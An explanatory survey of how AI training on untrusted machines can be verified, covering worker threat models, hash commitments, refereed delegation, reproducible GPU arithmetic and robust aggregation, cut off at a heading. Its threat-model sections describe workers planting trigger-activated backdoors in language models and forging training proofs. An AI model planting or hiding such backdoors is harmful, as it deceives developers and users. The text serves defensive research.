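# Who must be trusted when AI models are trained on other people's computers

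## How training runs on machines the owner does not control

Training an AI model means adjusting the numbers inside it, its weights, until its outputs come close to what its developer wants. Large models have billions of weights, and developers usually train them in data centres that they own or lease. Training can also run on strangers' machines, such as a rented server, volunteers' computers, or an open network that pays anyone who joins. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model that participants trained over ordinary internet connections, joining and leaving as they liked. According to a Fair Observer opinion article, *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), the developer Pluralis ran a training job for an 8-billion-parameter model in June 2026 across thousands of assorted graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that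 do most AI computation), some of them in gaming machines.

The owner is the party that commissions the training run and supplies its specification, and often the data. A worker is a machine outside the owner's control that does part of the training, or the person running that machine. The owner sends out instructions and gets files back. A file of weights does not show whether the worker ran the code as asked or ran something that took less computation, or whether it kept a copy of everything.

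Training on other people's computers descends from volunteer computing, in which people lend idle computer time to research. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search started in January 1996. SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, followed in 1999, and Folding@home, which simulates proteins, in 2000. Each drew several hundred thousand volunteers. The volunteers were in effect anonymous and some returned false results, so projects commonly gave the same job to at least two machines and compared the answers. The jobs were mostly independent, so a false result in SETI@home spoiled only one stretch of radio data. But each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so an error at step 1,000 carries into every later step.

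### One training step

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. Each training step begins with the forward pass, in which the computer feeds a batch of text through the model's layers. Each layer turns the numbers from the layer before it (the activations) into new ones, and the last layer produces the predictions. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong those predictions were. The computer then works backwards from the loss to calculate the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Finally, the weight update moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

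Suppose a model has one weight, w, and predicts w × x. For the input x = 2, the right answer is 6. With w = 2, the forward pass gives 4, and the squared-error loss is (4 − 6)² = 4. The gradient is 2 × (4 − 6) × 2 = −8, so the loss falls as w rises. With a step size of 0.05, the update moves w to 2 − 0.05 × (−8) = 2.4. The next prediction is 4.8, and the loss drops to 1.44. Each step of training a large model updates billions of weights in the same way, and the Covenant-72B run went through more than 110,000 steps.

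Most training programs also carry an optimizer state from one step to the next, typically running averages of past gradients that smooth the updates. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) write a step as a function f(θ, s, d), which takes the weights θ, the optimizer state s and the batch of data d and returns new weights and a new state. Given the same three inputs, an honest step has one correct result, apart from small rounding differences between chips, so anyone who has those inputs can check the step by recomputing it. A dishonest worker can interfere with the weights, the optimizer state, the data or the function itself.

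### Who takes part

Besides the owner and the workers, most runs have a coordinator, the party or software that hands out work and decides who takes part, and a validator, which checks or scores what workers submit. One organisation often fills several of these roles. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model with help from outside contributors. The coordinating software ran centrally, and the validators and the machines that updated the weights stayed on the trusted side. The paper acknowledges that the central coordinator is a potential single point of failure and brings its own trust assumptions.

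A coordinator can run a whitelisted network, which admits only participants approved in advance, or a permissionless one, which anyone who meets the technical requirements can join without being approved or identified. Those requirements can be steep. Covenant-72B was trained on a permissionless network, but Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to provide at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre GPUs.

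The owner depends on the hardware maker throughout the run, even though the maker takes no part in it. The maker's chips have to do the arithmetic correctly. Some chips also contain a trusted execution environment, which is designed to keep code and data hidden from the machine's operator. With those chips, the owner relies on the maker for secrecy too.

### Four ways to send the work out

The simplest arrangement gives the whole job to one provider. The owner hands over the code and data and gets trained weights back. Liu and Sharma analyse a trainer in this position and assume it has full user-level control over the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage. They are concerned with researchers who publish claims about models, such as a team that secretly trains on the questions from a test whose results it will later report. An owner who hires a provider is relying on a trainer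 with the same control.

A second arrangement gives many workers a full copy of the model, and each trains its copy on a different share of the data. If they merged their copies after every step, each worker would have to send a gradient as large as the model over a home or office connection each time. Lidin and colleagues had participants merge only after 30 local steps. Each worker r starts a round from the shared weights θ, trains until its copy has weights θᵣ, and reports the difference Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ, a pseudo-gradient that covers all the steps in the round. The workers average the pseudo-gradients and subtract the average, times a step size, from θ, so that all copies match again. Compression shrank each message more than 146-fold. The arrangement needs a lot of memory, because every worker has to hold and train the entire model.

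Plain averaging lets a single dishonest worker corrupt the merged model. Suppose there are R workers, one of them dishonest, and the honest workers' submissions sum to S. If the dishonest worker knows S, it can make the average equal any vector v by submitting R × v − S. If it does not know S, it can still outweigh the others with a large enough submission.

The third arrangement splits the model itself into pipeline stages. Each worker holds one stage, a block of consecutive layers, and passes its output to the next, so a machine far too small for the whole model can still take part. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) describes how activations travel forward from stage to stage until the last stage computes the loss, and gradients of the activations then travel back through the stages. Each worker uses these gradients to update its own block. Several workers usually hold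 copies of the same stage and process different batches. The stages need fast connections because they exchange data for every batch, and a worker that drops out interrupts the pipeline it belongs to.

When the model is split across workers, a bad activation goes straight into the next worker's computation, whereas in a full-copy run a validator can check each submission before it is merged with the others. Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that later layers can amplify a small corruption until it becomes visible several stages later, so a detector may well flag an honest worker.

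The fourth arrangement is used for reinforcement learning, a later phase of training in which the model writes answers, a scoring program rewards the good ones, and an update makes such answers more likely. These answers are called rollouts. Generating them takes most of the computation but needs little communication, so the work is easy to distribute. In INTELLECT-2, outside workers downloaded the current weights, generated solutions to mathematics and coding problems, and uploaded them. Validators checked the files, and trusted machines updated the weights. The outside workers did roughly 4.5 times as much computation as the trusted side. They did not directly change the owner's copy of the weights, but the owner trained the model on their solutions.

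In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) study training without a central trainer, where groups of nodes share their rollouts and each node updates its own model. The scoring program usually checks the format and the final answer, not every word of the solution. Dishonest nodes can therefore put unwanted text into otherwise correct solutions, and the honest nodes' models learn it along with the mathematics.

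Federated learning resembles the full-copy arrangement, except that the data to be kept secret belongs to the participants instead of the owner. Participants, such as hospitals or phone users, train on their own data locally and send out only changes to the weights. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a recent example with no central server, in which each node trains on private data and sends its neighbours an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a larger model. In the four arrangements above, the owner normally knows which data a worker should have used and can in principle repeat the work. In federated learning nobody else has the participant's data, so an outsider cannot repeat the participant's step. A participant who doctors the local data can also
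 do every calculation correctly, which leaves no error for a check to find.

### What the owner wants and what workers may do

An owner may want four things from a run. The result should be correct, meaning that the weights are those the agreed procedure would have produced on the agreed data. The data may have to stay secret, and so may the weights, which are expensive to produce but easy to copy. The run also has to finish. A worker can meet one of these requirements and violate another, for example by computing every step exactly and then selling the weights. Not every owner needs all four. Lidin et al. and Jaghouar et al. released their models openly, so a worker who kept a copy of the weights gained little, since they would soon be public anyway.

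The owner can repair some of these failures more fully than others. In *Do Trust Models Deserve Their Title*, an essay which HackerNoon reprinted, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin distinguishes liveness failures from safety failures. A liveness failure temporarily prevents people from doing something they want to do, while a safety failure is something the system was meant to prevent. A stalled training run is a liveness failure, and the owner can resume it from the last saved copy of the weights. A false result is a safety failure, and the owner may be able to recover from it using the same copy if somebody notices soon enough, but the owner cannot undo a data leak.

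Workers misbehave for different reasons, and a protection that stops one kind of worker may not stop another. A lazy worker wants full reward for less work. Jaghouar and colleagues check for workers who cut answers short (long ones take more compute to generate), substitute a smaller model, or pick easy problems. Lidin and colleagues try to catch participants who copy somebody else's update. A curious worker does the job as asked but reads or keeps the data that passes through the machine. Checking results cannot expose this worker, because the results are correct. A malicious worker wants to damage or steer the model and may put in more effort than an honest one. Workers of any kind may also collude, and two machines that submit the same false result will defeat a validator that only compares their results.

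Researchers who want a guarantee against all of this use the term "Byzantine worker" for a machine that may behave in any way. The definition deliberately ignores motive, so it covers a machine with failing memory as well as one controlled by a saboteur.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in the prompt. It is the hardest attack by a malicious worker for victims to notice, because the model passes ordinary tests, which do not contain the trigger. A worker can plant a backdoor with access to only part of the model. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, did it from a single stage in the middle of a pipeline. The attacker can also follow every visible rule. The malicious nodes in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* take part in every round and send their adapters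 to all their neighbours on time, but they alter their own data and training so that the neighbours' models refuse any request that carries the trigger.

How much a worker sees, and how much harm one can do without help, depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | What a worker sees | What one dishonest worker can do if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole job to one provider | The code, all the training data and every version of the weights | Skip or change steps, train on undeclared data, plant a backdoor, copy everything, abandon the job |
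| Full copies, merged now and then | The whole model at each merge, its own share of the data, often the other workers' updates | Submit an empty, copied or harmful update, outweigh the honest workers, copy the weights |
| Pipeline stages | Its own block of weights and the activations and gradients that pass through; the training text itself at the first stage | Corrupt the work of every later stage, plant a backdoor, hold up its line |
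| Rollouts for reinforcement learning | The whole current model and the problems it has to answer | Send cheap or invented text, slip unwanted content into correct answers, copy the weights |
| Federated learning, for contrast | The shared model and its own private data | Train on doctored data that no one else can inspect, plant a backdoor, copy the shared model |

Splitting the model into pipeline stages is the only arrangement here that prevents any single worker from getting all the weights. The protection is weak, because workers can reconstruct the full model if one from each stage colludes.

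### Hash commitments and Merkle trees

Many of the checks on workers depend on stopping them from changing a result after they report it. This is done with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different string, and no publicly known method finds two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A worker who publishes the hash of a result has made a commitment, because the worker cannot swap the data later without anyone noticing. Owners can make commitments in the same way. In INTELLECT-2, the training machines published the SHA-256 hash of each new set of weights, about 62 gigabytes. Every worker compared it with the hash of the file it had downloaded and discarded the file if the two did not match.

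A commitment does not show that the data is correct, because a worker can commit to a false result as easily as to a true one. Someone still has to check the result.

Liu and Sharma cover a long run by linking the commitments in a chain. Each training step gets a record that includes information about the previous one, so changing an old record breaks the links that follow. A Merkle tree serves a related purpose and makes it easy to check one item out of very many. Buterin, in *Proof of Stake*, describes how Bitcoin uses one to store transactions. The data sits in the leaves at the bottom. Each node above is the hash of its two children, up to a single hash called the root, so changing any leaf changes the root. To prove that a leaf belongs under a published root, a worker shows the leaf and the neighbouring hash at each level on the way up. A tree with 1,048,576 leaves requires 20 such hashes.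 A worker could therefore commit to a million training steps with one short string before learning which steps the validator will ask to see.

### Kinds of trust assumption

Every protection depends on some trust assumption, a claim about someone's honesty or competence that must be true for a guarantee to hold. The essay on HackerNoon classifies these assumptions by how many participants, out of the total, must behave as expected. Its other criteria are whether those participants must be altruistic or can simply seek profit, and how much damage results if they don't behave as expected.

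The weakest setups require every participant to be honest. These include plain averaging of updates and unchecked pipelines, where a single bad stage ruins the batch for everyone.

Other systems need only an honest majority. Blockchains rely on one, as do most methods that compare workers with one another and discard the outliers. But an open network counts that majority by account, and accounts are easy to create. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many participants, so 60 of 100 apparently separate workers may be one person. Bitcoin guards against this by requiring a large amount of computation for each new block of transactions, and extra accounts do not supply that computation. A whitelist guards against it by admitting only people whose identities are known, so the network is no longer open.

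Requiring at least one honest participant is a much weaker demand than requiring an honest majority. Suppose a worker commits to its steps, and anyone may recompute them, publish proof of an error and have the result thrown out. One honest checker is then enough, however many dishonest ones there are. Buterin argues in the HackerNoon essay that this is far closer to needing no trust at all than to needing an honest majority. But someone honest still has to do the checking, which takes effort and, by default, at least a little altruism. To check training, that person also needs the data, which the owner may not want to share if it is confidential.

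Some guarantees depend only on mathematics, not on any participant being honest. Liu and Sharma's proofs assume that the trainer has limited computing power and cannot break the hash functions, signatures and commitments. To save time, their practical system also runs a deliberately scrambled program next to the trainer. This requires what they call an engineering assumption, that the trainer cannot forge the program's behaviour, extract its code or modify it undetected. Anyone relying on this faster version must therefore trust the scrambling as well as the mathematics. Even a scheme whose proofs rely only on mathematics depends on a few competent people having read its code, because software has bugs.

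With secure hardware, the owner can trust only the chip maker and none of the workers, but no other party can substitute for the chip maker if it fails. A flaw in a widely used chip design would expose all the workers that use it, including those the owner chose because they were independent of each other.

Actual systems combine several assumptions. Dolatabadi and colleagues place trusted verifiers between the pipeline stages, allow only honest workers during a warm-up period, and assign the first and last stages to honest workers. They also assume that fewer than half of the workers at each stage are malicious. This is a strong condition because it must hold at every stage. In a run with ten stages and eight workers at each, an attacker who gets four machines into the same stage violates it, even if the other 76 workers are honest.

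## Checking work by doing it again

The most direct way to check a worker's job is to run it again and compare the results, which researchers call re-execution. Volunteer computing projects used it against cheats long before anyone trained language models on strangers' machines.

### Duplicate tasks and spot checks

SETI@home did not pay its volunteers, but it published a ranking of the biggest contributors, and some people faked results to climb it. *The Search for E.T. Yields Earthly Cheats* (Biersdorfer, 2001) reported that cheats appeared to have tampered with fewer than 1% of the work units. David Anderson, who coordinated the project, estimated that catching them still took half of SETI@home's resources in some months. If the project cancelled a cheat's account, the cheat could open another.

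Anderson also led the development of BOINC, open-source software that SETI@home adopted in 2005 and many other volunteer projects use. As Anderson (2019) explains in *BOINC*, the standard check is to send each job to two unrelated computers. If their results agree, the server accepts them. Otherwise, it sends the job to a third computer, and keeps adding computers until enough results match or it reaches a limit. According to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013), BOINC's basic design principle is that everything except the project's own servers is unreliable and possibly malicious. BOINC sends the copies of a job to different volunteers, so nobody checks their own work.

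Two computers can do the same job correctly and still return slightly different numbers, because processors round differently. SETI@home therefore treated two results as matching if their frequencies were within 0.1 hertz and their signal strengths within 1%, according to *SETI@home* (2025), an account by the project's team. Such tolerances suit calculations in which small differences stay small, but in many physical simulations the differences grow. BOINC can instead sort computers into classes that give identical results and send all copies of a job to the same class.

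Doing every job twice halved SETI@home's effective computing power. BOINC reduces this overhead with adaptive replication. The server counts each computer's consecutive confirmed results, and above a threshold it duplicates only some of that computer's jobs, fewer and fewer as the count rises. A trusted computer that fails a check loses that status until it has returned a number of valid results. At SETI@home this cut the overhead to a few percent. Someone could exploit the system by working honestly for a long time and cheating once checks have become rare, but in a project with millions of separate jobs this would spoil very little of the work.

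Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* compares duplication with spot checks, in which the server redoes only a random share of the tasks. If a check exposes a false result, the server discards everything that worker has submitted and, where it can, bars the worker permanently. If the server checks 5% of tasks, a worker who cheats on 50 of them escapes detection with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, while a worker who cheats once escapes 95% of the time. Spot checks therefore work well against lazy workers, who have to cheat often to save much computation, but badly against a saboteur who needs only one well-placed false result. The risk of losing a large enough deposit can make cheating unprofitable even with a 5% chance of being caught, but this deters only people who cheat for money.

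Spot checks also depend on keeping saboteurs out once the server has caught them. If 10% of workers are saboteurs, 5% of tasks are spot checks and each worker does 50 tasks, then by Sarmenta's formula at most about 1.6% of accepted results are false. If saboteurs can leave after 25 tasks and return under a new name, the limit rises to about 8%, which is hardly better than the 10% expected with no checks.

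Duplication is vulnerable to collusion. Suppose 10% of workers collude and always submit the same false answer. About 1% of random pairs then consist of two colluders, whose answers match. In another 18% of pairs, a colluder disagrees with an honest worker and a third worker breaks the tie. That third worker is a colluder one time in ten, which adds 1.8%, so the server accepts a false answer for about 2.8% of jobs. Colluders who can find out who else has the same job can avoid detection entirely by cheating only when both copies go to members of the group.

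Requiring more matching answers lowers the error rate quickly if saboteurs are rare, but not if they are common. Sarmenta estimates that if 20% of workers are saboteurs, reducing false results to one in a million by voting alone would take more than 32 times as much computation as doing each task once. A method that combines voting with spot checks needed only about three times as much. It scores each result by how many workers agree on it and how many spot checks those workers have passed, and has the task redone until the score is high enough.

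### Settling a disagreement with a referee

Each step in a training run builds on the one before, so an owner cannot ignore even a small percentage of false steps. The owner could give the entire run to several workers and accept the final weights that most of them report, but that requires an honest majority. Refereed delegation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed in 2013 for ordinary computer programs, requires only one honest worker. If two workers start from the same state and end in different ones, they must have diverged at some first step. A referee who finds that step can recompute it without running the rest of the program.

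In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to machine learning. Most of them work at Gensyn, a company building a network for machine learning on untrusted machines. The referee needs little computing power and may be the owner. Before the run, the owner fixes the model, the starting weights, the data and the settings, including the source of random numbers, so that an honest run has only one possible outcome. Each worker then trains the model, saving copies of the weights and optimizer state, called checkpoints, along the way. Each worker sends the referee a hash of its final checkpoint. If the hashes match, the referee accepts the result and does nothing more.

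If they differ, the referee first looks for the training step where the workers' results diverged. Suppose the run had 8,000 steps and each worker saved 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps. The workers send the hashes of all 20, which match at step 2,400 but not at step 2,800. Both workers then repeat those 400 steps and report a hash every 20 steps. The referee picks the first 20-step interval that ends in a disagreement, and the workers repeat it with a hash after every step. These hashes might show, say, that the workers agree on the state before step 2,647 but disagree on the state after it. To find that step, each worker has repeated 420 steps, about 5% of the run, and sent only hashes, which are short strings.

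If the workers save more checkpoints, they repeat less of the run but store more data. For an 8-billion-parameter model, 20 copies of the weights alone take up a few hundred gigabytes. Saving 100 copies cuts the repeated work to about 1% of the run but takes a few terabytes.

A single step of a large model is still too much for a weak referee to rerun, so the search continues inside the step. Both workers list the step's operators, such as matrix multiplications, in the same order, from the forward pass through to the weight update. For each operator, a worker hashes a record containing the operation, its connections to other operators, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. These records are the leaves of a Merkle tree, whose root is the checkpoint hash that the worker has already sent. The referee confirms that the records produce that root, which stops a worker from changing them during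 the dispute. The referee then finds the first record on which the workers differ.

What happens next depends on the difference:

- If the workers disagree about the operation or its connections, the referee looks them up in the owner's specification.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee asks where it came from. It is either part of the starting checkpoint, in which case the honest worker can prove this with a Merkle path, or the output of an earlier operator, on which both workers have already agreed.
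- If they agree on the operation and inputs but not on the output, the referee obtains the inputs and recomputes that one operator.

Arun and colleagues estimate that settling a dispute over a single operator takes about a hundredth of the computation and communication needed to settle one over the whole step. If a single operator is still too large, the referee can split it into smaller pieces and continue the search.

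With more than two workers, the referee settles disagreements between two workers at a time. If at least one worker is honest, the referee is guaranteed to accept that worker's result. If none are honest, the referee exposes all but one of the workers who gave different answers, and accepts a false result from the last. If they all submit the same false weights, there is no dispute and the referee accepts the weights immediately.

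Under these rules, an extra worker helps much more than an extra vote. If 10% of available workers collude and the owner picks three at random, all three are colluders about 0.1% of the time, whereas a majority vote among three would go wrong 2.8% of the time. This assumes the workers are independent. Arun and colleagues say the system needs a healthy supply of workers who are unlikely to collude or to share faults, as workers renting from the same data centre might. In a Sybil attack, one person can defeat the scheme by filling every place with their own machines. Each additional worker is also one more party that sees all the data and the weights.

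### Why honest machines disagree

Verde also needs bitwise reproducibility, meaning that honest runs of the same program give identical results down to the last bit. Without it, the referee would find a first difference between two honest workers' results and wrongly conclude that one of them had cheated.

Ordinary training software does not provide this, because computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Adding from left to right gives 1.00, because the sum rounds back to 1.00 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of threads, and GPU models with different numbers and sizes of computing units divide it differently, so they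 add the same numbers in a different order.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on one type of GPU matched exactly. Between types, the weights moved further apart as training went on, because later steps build on earlier differences.

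*OPEN-1B* (2026) uses "determinism" for getting the same result again on the same machine and "reproducibility" for getting it on different hardware. Most training software has a deterministic mode, which is supposed to guarantee only determinism and sometimes fails. In tests reported in *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), two runs of a language model on an Nvidia GH200, using the common 16-bit number format BF16, produced outputs that matched exactly at only 30% of positions. Deterministic mode did not help. The cause was one library's routine for attention, the operation that relates words in a text to each other. With that routine switched off, repeated runs matched everywhere and were no slower.

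An owner could follow BOINC's approach and compare results only between workers with the same GPU model and software. That would shrink the pool of workers, and anyone checking the result would need the same hardware.

### Fixing the order of addition

Arun and colleagues instead wrote RepOps, a library of operators that add in the same order on every GPU. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a sum of many products. RepOps computes the entries in parallel, since they do not affect one another, but adds the products within each entry in a fixed order. It also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials and sines.

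The fixed sequence leaves part of the GPU idle, especially when the matrices are small. The slowdown also depends on the GPU. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost far more time on a T4 than on an A100, which has more memory and moves data faster. The table shows how much longer programs took with RepOps than with PyTorch (the standard training software) and Nvidia's optimised routines. All the tests used FP32, a 32-bit number format.

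| Model | GPU | Extra time to run the model | Extra time to train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama-3.1-1B | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-3.1-1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (training a small adapter only) |

An owner who hires two workers with A100s to train the 1-billion-parameter Llama model pays for about 3.3 times the plain computation (2 × 1.67). With T4s, the multiple is about 9.5. Both are far below the multiple for a cryptographic proof, which Arun and colleagues put at 10,000 or more. Hiring one worker and having a validator repeat a random 5% of the run would reduce the A100 total to about 1.75 times, but a single false step would usually go unnoticed.

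The real multiple is probably higher than 3.3, because developers commonly train in 16-bit formats to save memory and time. RepOps supported only FP32, the format for which GPUs most widely follow a common arithmetic standard. Its developers could not train the 8-billion-parameter model in FP32 because it did not fit in their GPUs' memory. RepOps also guaranteed matching results only if each worker used a single GPU, so it could not have done so for a run like Covenant-72B, in which each participant used at least eight.

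Srivastava and colleagues control the rounding rather than the order of addition. The worker computes in a more precise format than the owner asked for, such as 64 bits instead of 32, and rounds after each layer. Differences between GPUs usually affect only the extra digits, so rounding removes them. Occasionally a value falls so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one GPU rounds up and the other rounds down. The worker therefore logs its rounding directions, and an auditor who repeats the run follows the log wherever the two would otherwise round differently.

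This gave identical weights on all three GPU types for an image model with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2, an early language model, with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. If the auditor's result differs from the worker's, the auditor and worker search a Merkle tree of checkpoints to find where their runs diverged, much as in Verde.

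Storage is the main drawback. The GPT-2 log took 18 megabytes per step, and each step processed only 512 tokens (words or word fragments), so at the same rate a billion tokens would fill about 35 terabytes. Almost all of the log went unused, since the auditor needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step. Arun and colleagues also object that the differences are not guaranteed to stay in the extra digits. A dishonest worker who knows which GPU the auditor uses can also manipulate the log by choosing the rounding direction in the close cases. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this lets the worker choose only among nearly identical models trained on the agreed data, not plant a chosen backdoor, but they leave a full analysis to later research.

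### Reproducible training in 2026

Newer systems have removed much of what limited RepOps. *CertiSum* (2026) covers training in MXFP4, a format that stores most numbers in four bits. The products of such short numbers can often be added in a 32-bit running total without rounding, so the order of addition makes no difference. CertiSum establishes where this holds and uses exact routines elsewhere. Training gives identical bits on AMD and Nvidia GPUs, even when the developer changes how the GPUs split the batch, the matrices or the text, and it often runs faster than ordinary BF16 training. For an owner who can accept four-bit training, two workers might cost little more than twice as much as one.

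OPEN-1B is a pretraining run (the first and longest phase of training) in which anyone can audit any step bit for bit. The checking software runs on Nvidia GPUs, x86 and ARM processors, and Apple's chips. Because checkers no longer need the same hardware as the worker, it is easier to find the one honest checker that these schemes depend on.

Developers also have their own reasons to want reproducible arithmetic. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates the rollouts and another trains on them, and if the two round differently, they are in effect running slightly different models. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, is deterministic from end to end. It also cites a figure for models that are only generating text, where fixing the order of operations reduces matrix-multiplication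 speed by about 20%. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes ReproFuse, which is also only for running models. It keeps weights in BF16 and does the arithmetic in FP32 in a fixed order.

Gensyn has taken its product in the same direction. *Introducing REE* describes a package built on RepOps that lets a user rerun a model and get the same output on a different type of GPU. Gensyn reported in patch notes dated 20 April 2026 that it had cut the overhead of reproducible mode threefold and added support for models of up to 72 billion parameters, split into pipeline stages. Its network went live two days later with Delphi, a markets platform, as the first application, according to Binance's *Gensyn's Vision*. REE reruns inference, the use of a finished model, so its release does not show that Verde can settle disputes over paid training.

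### Accepting small differences

The alternative is to let results differ between GPUs and set a limit on how much. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) does this for disputes about a model's output. A worker publishes a commitment to its result, and anyone may rerun the model and challenge the result before a deadline. The two sides then narrow the dispute to one operator, as in Verde, but ignore differences below a set tolerance.

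TAO has two tolerances for each operator. The looser one is the largest error that rounding could mathematically cause. The tighter one comes from measurements on four types of GPU, and for language models it is 100 to 1,000 times smaller. When Yao and colleagues attacked the system with small, carefully chosen errors, up to 2.4% of attempts on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded against the looser tolerance and none against the tighter one. The looser check needs no vote, but to apply the tighter one, a committee reruns the disputed operator and votes, so most of its members must be honest.

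The settings TAO needs slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3%, and a dispute required the challenger to do between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of one forward pass. So the owner avoids the overhead of RepOps but, in close cases, has to trust a majority instead of one honest party. Yao and colleagues tested finished models in FP32. For training, they only outline an extension that would first search for the disputed step. They found that permitted errors did not build up within a single pass. But a worker in a long training run could push the weights slightly in the same direction at every step, and their experiments do not rule out that these changes would add up.

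### Checking selected checkpoints

Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, is meant to check training without a second full run. The worker saves checkpoints during training and hands them over with the record of the run. A validator reruns some of the segments between checkpoints and accepts the record if the results are close enough to the saved ones. As Arun and colleagues describe it, the validator picks the segments in which the weights changed most, on the assumption that honest training changes them in small steps.

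The validator has to allow for differences between GPUs, so a forger can keep false steps within that allowance. A forger who knows that the validator examines only the largest changes can also include a few genuine large steps and hide false steps among the small ones. Thudi and colleagues in 2022 and Fang and colleagues in 2023 showed that workers can forge these proofs. Closer checking requires more checkpoints, which take up a lot of storage. For GPT-2, Srivastava and colleagues calculate that saving the weights would take 2.78 gigabytes per step, more than 140 times the size of their rounding log.

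Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud designed proof-of-training-data to test whether a worker used the declared data. A model tends to do unusually well, for a short time, on examples it has just seen, so the validator checks whether the model at a given checkpoint does unusually well on the data the worker claims to have used just before the checkpoint. According to Srivastava and colleagues, the method withstands several known attacks on proof-of-learning, but it works only for supervised learning (training on examples with known right answers), and the brief overfitting it relies on may not always occur. The method looks for traces of the declared data, so a worker who trained on all of that data and added a few poisoned examples might still pass.

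## Combining updates from participants who each train a full copy

Rerunning a worker's job is a useful check only if the job has one right answer. In some open runs there isn't one right answer, because the coordinator lets workers tune their code or train on extra data if this improves the model. When every worker trains a full copy, the coordinator can instead compare the workers' updates with one another or test them on the model. This is possible because the workers start each round from the same weights and send back their updates, called pseudo-gradients.

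Suppose five workers report changes of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −50 to a single weight. The mean is −9.2, so plain averaging moves the weight a long way in the wrong direction, even though four of the five workers agree. Taking the median instead gives 1.0. Methods that limit the influence of outliers are called robust aggregation.

### Rules that resist outliers

Most of the common rules date from 2017 to 2021. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a paper about hospitals that train a model together, defines them. Below, n is the number of workers and f is the number of dishonest workers the coordinator allows for.

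- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value separately for each weight, which gives 1.0 in the example.
- The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values for each weight and averages the rest. With f = 1, it drops 1.1 and −50 and gives about 0.97.
- Krum compares whole updates. It adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the lowest total. In the example each update has two such neighbours. The totals are 0.01 for either 1.0, 0.02 for 0.9 and 1.1, and about 5,192 for −50, so Krum returns 1.0. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the lowest totals.
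- Centred clipping starts from a reference point, such as the previous round's result. If an update is further from that point than a set radius, the rule pulls it in to the radius before averaging. With a reference point of 1.0 and a radius of 0.5, −50 becomes 0.5 and the average is 0.9.

*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) points out that no rule of this kind works once half the workers are dishonest. If two equal groups report different numbers, the numbers alone do not show which group is honest. When fewer than half the workers are dishonest, the median always lies within the range of the honest values. Some rules tolerate fewer dishonest workers than the median does. Bulyan, which combines Krum with trimming, needs at least 4f + 3 workers to tolerate f dishonest ones, so it can handle four among 20.

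The guarantees get weaker well before the limit. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) rates a rule by a coefficient κ, where lower is better. The squared distance between the rule's result and the honest workers' average is at most κ times the average squared distance of the honest updates from that average. If b of the n workers are dishonest, no rule can have a κ below b / (n − 2b). For ten workers, this minimum is 0.33 with two dishonest workers and 2 with four, and with five the formula divides by zero. Actual rules have a higher κ. By the formulas in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025), when the number of dishonest workers among the ten goes from two to four, κ rises from 8 to 18 for Krum and from 2.7 to 36 for the trimmed mean.

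Centred clipping with a fixed radius has no finite κ. If seven honest workers all submit 0 and three dishonest ones submit half the radius, the rule clips nothing and the result moves away from 0, although the honest workers agree perfectly. The rule does limit how far one worker can pull the average in a single pass, to the radius divided by the number of workers.

Developers often preferred Multi-Krum to Krum because it performed better, even before anyone had proved that Multi-Krum is robust. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof.

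### Hiding among honest differences

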